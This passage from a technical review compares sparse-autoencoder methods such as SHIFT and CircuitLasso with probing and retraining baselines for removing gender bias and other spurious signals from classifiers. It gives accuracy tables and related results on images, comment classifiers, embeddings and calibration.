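Deleting gendered words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. But once someone has found the problem by inspecting the latents, fixing the data may be easier than editing the network. The post criticises the test more than the method, and suggests trying SHIFT on problems that can't be traced to particular words, such as detecting deception.

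Simpler methods have also outperformed SHIFT on larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on two Gemma models and introduced a faster method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso uses the lasso to predict the profession from the SAE latents of one layer, and a person then removes the latents related to gender. Sparse probing, also in the table, is another classifier built on a small number of SAE latents, with irrelevant ones removed.

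| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 90.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
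| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT's accuracy is more than 17 points below that of concept bottleneck probing on both models. Retraining closes the gap, although concept bottleneck probing still does slightly better on the worst group with Gemma-2-9B.

SHIFT seems to have removed the gender bias on Gemma-2-2B despite the poor results, since the classifier's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. With four equal groups, the three scores together imply that the classifier was right about 44% of the time on either male nurses or female professors, and about 99% of the time on the other. It probably favoured one profession regardless of gender. As with the comment classifiers that fell to exactly 50% in the earlier ablation tests, the information needed to tell the classes apart was probably still present,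 but the threshold was wrong.

CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting latents. But CircuitLasso fits a new classifier directly on the SAE latents, even before any retraining, so its success is weaker evidence than SHIFT's of how the original classifier reached its answers.

Other researchers have automated SHIFT to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the person with a classifier trained to predict the unwanted signal, removes the latents that matter most to it, and computes:

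score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

For the Pythia results above, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The automated version needs labels for the unwanted signal, so it can't test whether a person would have discovered the problem. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that a single SAE could be enough, and that SAEs reached an average of 85% of their final score in the first tenth of training. Chanin's audit later found this kind of score unreliable for ranking SAEs.

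### Repairs on other tasks

Retraining with labels for the bias also has a large advantage on images. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) identifies biased concepts and corrects for them while the network runs, without retraining or labels for the bias. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, this raised accuracy for the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Retraining only the last layer with labels for the bias gave 88.3% with the same type of network. This simpler repair needs much more information, but it is the much better choice where the labels are available.

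*UNMASK* (2026) identifies ten possible shortcuts in classifiers of online comments and compares repairs for the classifiers. A BERT classifier started with a worst-group accuracy of 59.0%. LEACE, which erases information that a linear classifier could use, raised it to 65.5%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 70.7%. Retraining with only the nine shortcuts that passed a causal test gave 71.8%, but this further gain is smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, a related model, showed no consistent gain. Verifying that a classifier relies on a feature may therefore matter for the explanation without improving the repair much.

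In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tried, without labels, to remove unwanted information, such as a document's language or source, from embeddings used for search and clustering. An SAE-based method improved on the original embeddings on average, but it didn't consistently beat removing an equally large part of the embedding along the directions in which documents varied most. They warn that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the unwanted information when a linear one can't, so the removal can look more complete than it is.

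SAE latents don't necessarily make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers on eight data sets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Classifiers built on SAE latents often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

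Some attempts at repair fail because no single latent matters much. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing one latent throughout an image changed the classifier's output only slightly, after allowing for the SAE's reconstruction error. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar result for calibration, or how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. Removing each of 300 latents in turn changed the calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, while the paper's own method of adjusting activations directly reduced it by more than 15 points. Adjusting 50 to 300 of the most influential latents at once didn't improve calibration either, and often made it worse. Small individual effects don't rule out a large joint effect in other cases, though, since SHIFT worked by removing 55 latents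 together.
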